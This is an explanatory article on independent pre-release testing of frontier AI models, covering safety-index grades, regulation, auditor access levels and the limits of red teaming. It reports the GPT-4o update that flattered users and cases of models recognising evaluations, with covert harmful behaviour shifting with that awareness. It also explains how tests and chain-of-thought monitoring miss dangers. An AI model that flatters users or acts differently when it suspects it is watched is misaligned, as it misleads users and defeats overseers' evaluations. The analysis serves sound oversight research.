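Better rules for auditors help only where developers give them access, and several large developers have published no evidence that outsiders tested their latest models. Even the companies that invite the most testers limit what those testers can access and have them focus mainly on a few severe dangers.

### Nine developers compared

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had seven outside experts grade nine AI developers for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The experts used public documents up to 3 June 2026 and a survey, which only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered.

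The table shows the outside testers that the index lists for each company's leading model. The grades cover all risk assessment, including in-house tests. The 2025 grades come from the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which rated seven of the nine companies.

| Developer and model | Outside testers before release | Longest access | 2025 grade | 2026 grade |
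|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo, SecureBio, Irregular, CAISI, UK AISI and individual red teamers | Two to three weeks | C | C+ |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AISI | Not stated | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo, Dreadnode and Vaultis | Two to three weeks | C- | C+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Eight organisations, including Apollo, Irregular and SecureBio | Not stated | D | D+ |
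| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None named | – | F | D- |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None | – | F | F |
| DeepSeek, V4 | None named | – | F | F |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | None named | – | Not rated | F |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | None named | – | Not rated | F |

The number of testers doesn't determine the grade, since Meta had eight outside testers and got a D+. Anthropic used only UK AISI for Claude Opus 4.7, although it had also hired Apollo for Claude Opus 4 the year before.

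The bigger divide is between the first four companies and the rest. Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside tests before release. The other four may have had tests they didn't publicise, and the institute cannot check what companies leave out. xAI signed its testing agreement with CAISI in May 2026, so the American government may examine its later models.

One benchmark in the index, which measures how well AI agents resist malicious requests and prompt injection, suggests that the divide matters. GPT-5.5 scored 41.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 44.5, while models from xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all scored about 90 (lower is better). Outside testing may not explain the gap, because companies that pay for it probably also spend more on safeguards. And on Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark, which uses a fixed list of harmful requests, the top score of 0.98 out of 1 went to a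 Qwen model from Alibaba that had no known outside testing.

None of the nine companies reported having outside experts check its own dangerous-capability tests on these models, a step OpenAI had taken for gpt-oss. The winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had already called external reviews "far from independent", though it noted that more companies were conducting them.

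### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

A company can also use outside testers but disclose the testing late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, its equivalent of a system card, and published a short one about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the promise it made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to be open about how it tests its models.

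Google had explained that the March version was experimental. That explanation is weak, because members of the public were already using the model, and calling it experimental did nothing to protect them. Google also replied that it was keeping its commitments. It added that outside testers, including UK AISI, had examined the model, which is a reasonable answer to anyone who thought none had.

### What developers have to do

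In July 2023, seven US companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would test their models before release, partly with independent experts. The promise was voluntary and covered only models more powerful than those available at the time.

The European Union's code of practice requires much more of the companies that sign it. They must have qualified independent evaluators assess their most advanced models for serious risks, unless they have shown that a model is comparably safe to an earlier one or can't find evaluators after a reasonable effort. They must give the evaluators adequate access, information, time and computing power, and may not store or analyse the evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission.

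Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but the EU's AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes signing as one way to demonstrate compliance with the Act.

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, mainly requires disclosure. When a large developer launches a new model or substantially modifies an existing one, it must publish a summary of how much outside evaluators were involved. A company that used none can comply by saying so. The state can also fine a developer up to $1 million for violating the safety framework that the developer published, so a promise of outside testing there could become enforceable. Stelling and colleagues caution that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

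New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 contain the same duty to disclose. Starting in 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor will check whether the company has complied with the law, including its requirements for safety frameworks, but such an audit is different from testing a model. None of the three state laws requires a company to let outsiders test a model before launch, and the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary.

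### The harms that get less attention

The outside tests in the 2026 index mostly cover hacking, biological weapons, deception, loss of control and jailbreaks. Google's testers also looked at radicalisation, extremism and harm to democracy. The index records no test of a particular language or region for the four companies with named testers, though its short summaries might leave one out. A weakness like GPT-4's in Farsi could therefore have gone unnoticed.

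The companies' written policies also focus on known dangers. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, because their frameworks concentrate on fixed categories such as weapons and cyberattacks. These scores measure commitments, and a company may do open-ended probing without having committed to it, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that, in practice, most organisations also do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

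Everyday harms are harder to detect in a short test. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its measures probably understate them, including self-harm, psychosis associated with chatbots, damage to education and users' loss of independent thought. Families have sued OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed self-harm before a relative's suicide. Many of these harms may take months to develop, as may the attachment some people showed to GPT-4o during early testing.

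Developers have good reason to test for weapons risks first, since a single failure could kill a very large number of people, but that doesn't justify neglecting everyday harms. Longer studies of users and public records of incidents would be better ways to examine those harms than another week of red teaming.

### How a test misses a danger

A test produces a false negative when it fails to find a dangerous ability or tendency that a model has. Most outside testers have black-box access, meaning they can send the model requests and read its answers but cannot look inside it. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper that this is not enough for a rigorous audit. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), which announced the paper, adds that evaluators need to know both what a model does and why.

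In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues, including Casper, developed the argument into a scale with three levels of access. They believe these levels match the different standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: requests and answers, sometimes with the chain of thought or a helpful-only version | Minimal, such as the system prompt and a list of safeguards | Minor updates and low-risk models |
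| AL2 | Grey-box: some internal values, such as the probability of each possible next word, and the chance to fine-tune | Substantial, such as the methods behind the company's own tests | Releases with a significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box: a full view of the model's internal activity, and fuller control over fine-tuning | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports and details of the training data | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the test results |

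Suppose a model would give a dangerous one-word answer once in every 1,000 tries. A tester who asks the question 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing that answer. A tester with grey-box access, the second level, could read that answer's probability after asking once.

The Alignment Research Center could not fine-tune GPT-4, and fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting doesn't. White-box access can reveal even more. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which testers who altered a model's internal activity found dangerous abilities that questioning had missed.

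Evaluators who have too little information can also miss abilities that a model has. A model may fail a task because the task is beyond it, because its system prompt tells it not to help, or because the software around it is faulty. Faults in the early version of o1, for example, probably hid some of its ability from the British and American institutes. Evaluators can catch such errors if they see the company's own results. In one 2025 evaluation, OpenAI told METR only that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings.

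The EU's code treats 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually have to rely on tests they already have. OpenAI and Google reported in the 2026 index that their longest period of access was between two and three weeks, still short of the code's four.

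On this scale, the deepest model access that OpenAI, Google and Meta reported in the index was black-box. They removed refusals or filters for some testers, and OpenAI shared chains of thought. These steps make black-box tests far more informative. Testers of safeguards have sometimes had a little more access, as with Anthropic's classifiers.

Developers have reasons for holding back. Someone with access to a model's word probabilities can work out design details such as its size, and a leaked report on a safeguard's weaknesses would help attackers. The model may also change so much in 20 days that the results no longer describe the released version. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of this with secure interfaces, work on the company's premises and legal agreements, as other industries do. This seems right for a handful of established evaluators, but such arrangements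 would be harder to make for hundreds of individual red teamers.

### Before the launch and after it

A test before the public launch may still come after the company's own staff have started using the model, and the attack on Hugging Face shows why this order matters. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had deployed GPT-5.5 broadly inside the company before outsiders finished testing the model. Meta said outsiders finished testing Muse Spark before broad internal use, so it did better than OpenAI on this point despite its lower grade.

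Models can also become more dangerous after launch, in ways that a launch-day report doesn't cover. A developer might connect a model to web search, let it handle longer documents or allow customers to fine-tune it. Other companies can add to its abilities by building better software for running it as an agent, which increases the danger even though the developer has changed nothing. UK AISI has suggested testing models again whenever there is reason to think the risk has grown.

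The best-known failure of this kind was an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025, almost a year after the model's launch. The updated model flattered users excessively, praised their bad ideas, and encouraged their anger and doubts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI later wrote that some expert testers on its own staff, who routinely try out each new version, had thought before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, users in a small trial liked the update, and OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It launched the update and afterwards called that decision wrong.

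Somebody had noticed the problem, but OpenAI gave more weight to favourable numbers than to an uneasy impression. The warning did not come from outsiders, and it is not clear that outside testers would have prevented what happened, since an outsider with the same impression would have had even less influence. The case is better evidence for testing updates as well as new models, and for deciding in advance what the company will do when experienced testers are worried but the measurements look fine.

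### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, undermines the assumption that the model behaves during a test much as it will in use. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) gives an early example from Apollo, in which Claude 3.7 correctly recognised a test and decided not to misbehave.

Such suspicions soon became common. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) put the rate at 1% to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

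Anthropic's own figure for the same model is much lower, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post that examines the system card. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for signs of test awareness inside the model, and had another model score each transcript from an automated audit. In 43% of the transcripts, the signs were connected to something the model chose to do, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models.

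Both figures can be right, because they come from different tests and count different things. UK AISI counted cases in which the model considered that it might be being tested, whereas Anthropic counted those in which the suspicion seemed to affect a choice. Anthropic's figure, though lower, is arguably more worrying, since a model that notices a test but behaves as it otherwise would does not spoil the result. Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test.

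Readers most need to know how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. Hobbhahn reports that a model's covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed this awareness and decreased when they added it. A good result from a model that suspects it is being tested therefore probably makes the model look safer than it is. cheema complains, fairly, that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far, or even in which direction, awareness changed the behaviour of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic has been more open about the problem than it had to be, but the 43% figure alone isn't enough to correct a test score.

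More realistic tests might help for a while, but better models will probably recognize those as tests too. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need white-box access, which would let them look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested even when it doesn't write this down. At present, evaluators mainly look for such signs in the chain of thought. IAPS's policy brief *Evaluation Awareness* warns that competition may push developers towards models that no longer reason in readable text. Outside testers would then lose much of their evidence about whether a model had changed its behavior because it was being tested.

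### What 2,000 clean trials prove

Suppose a model never detects that it is being tested, and it passes on all 2,000 requests that testers picked at random from real use. It could still fail many times in wider use.

If the model fails at a rate *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5%, a threshold statisticians often use, when *p* is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. After 2,000 trials without a failure, the testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 0.15%, but a rate near that limit would still mean about 1,500 failures in every million uses. To bring the limit down to one in a million, they would need about three million trials without a failure.

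Red teaming doesn't provide even this modest assurance, because the formula works only for independent trials drawn at random from the uses people care about. Red teamers look where they expect a weakness and change their approach based on the last answer. Their attempts may also be nearly identical, as some of the Mechanical Turk workers' were, so 2,000 attempts might contain only 50 different ideas.

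In-house teams can get closer to a random sample of ordinary use. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI had the new model redo parts of its staff's recorded work with coding agents to measure how often the model misbehaved. Outside testers normally have no such records. Testers would also learn little about attackers from even a perfect sample of ordinary use, because attackers behave differently.

When a red team finds no problems, that may well be good evidence that ordinary customers won't run into any, since most of them aren't looking for problems as the red team was. It is much weaker evidence that the next determined attacker will fail.
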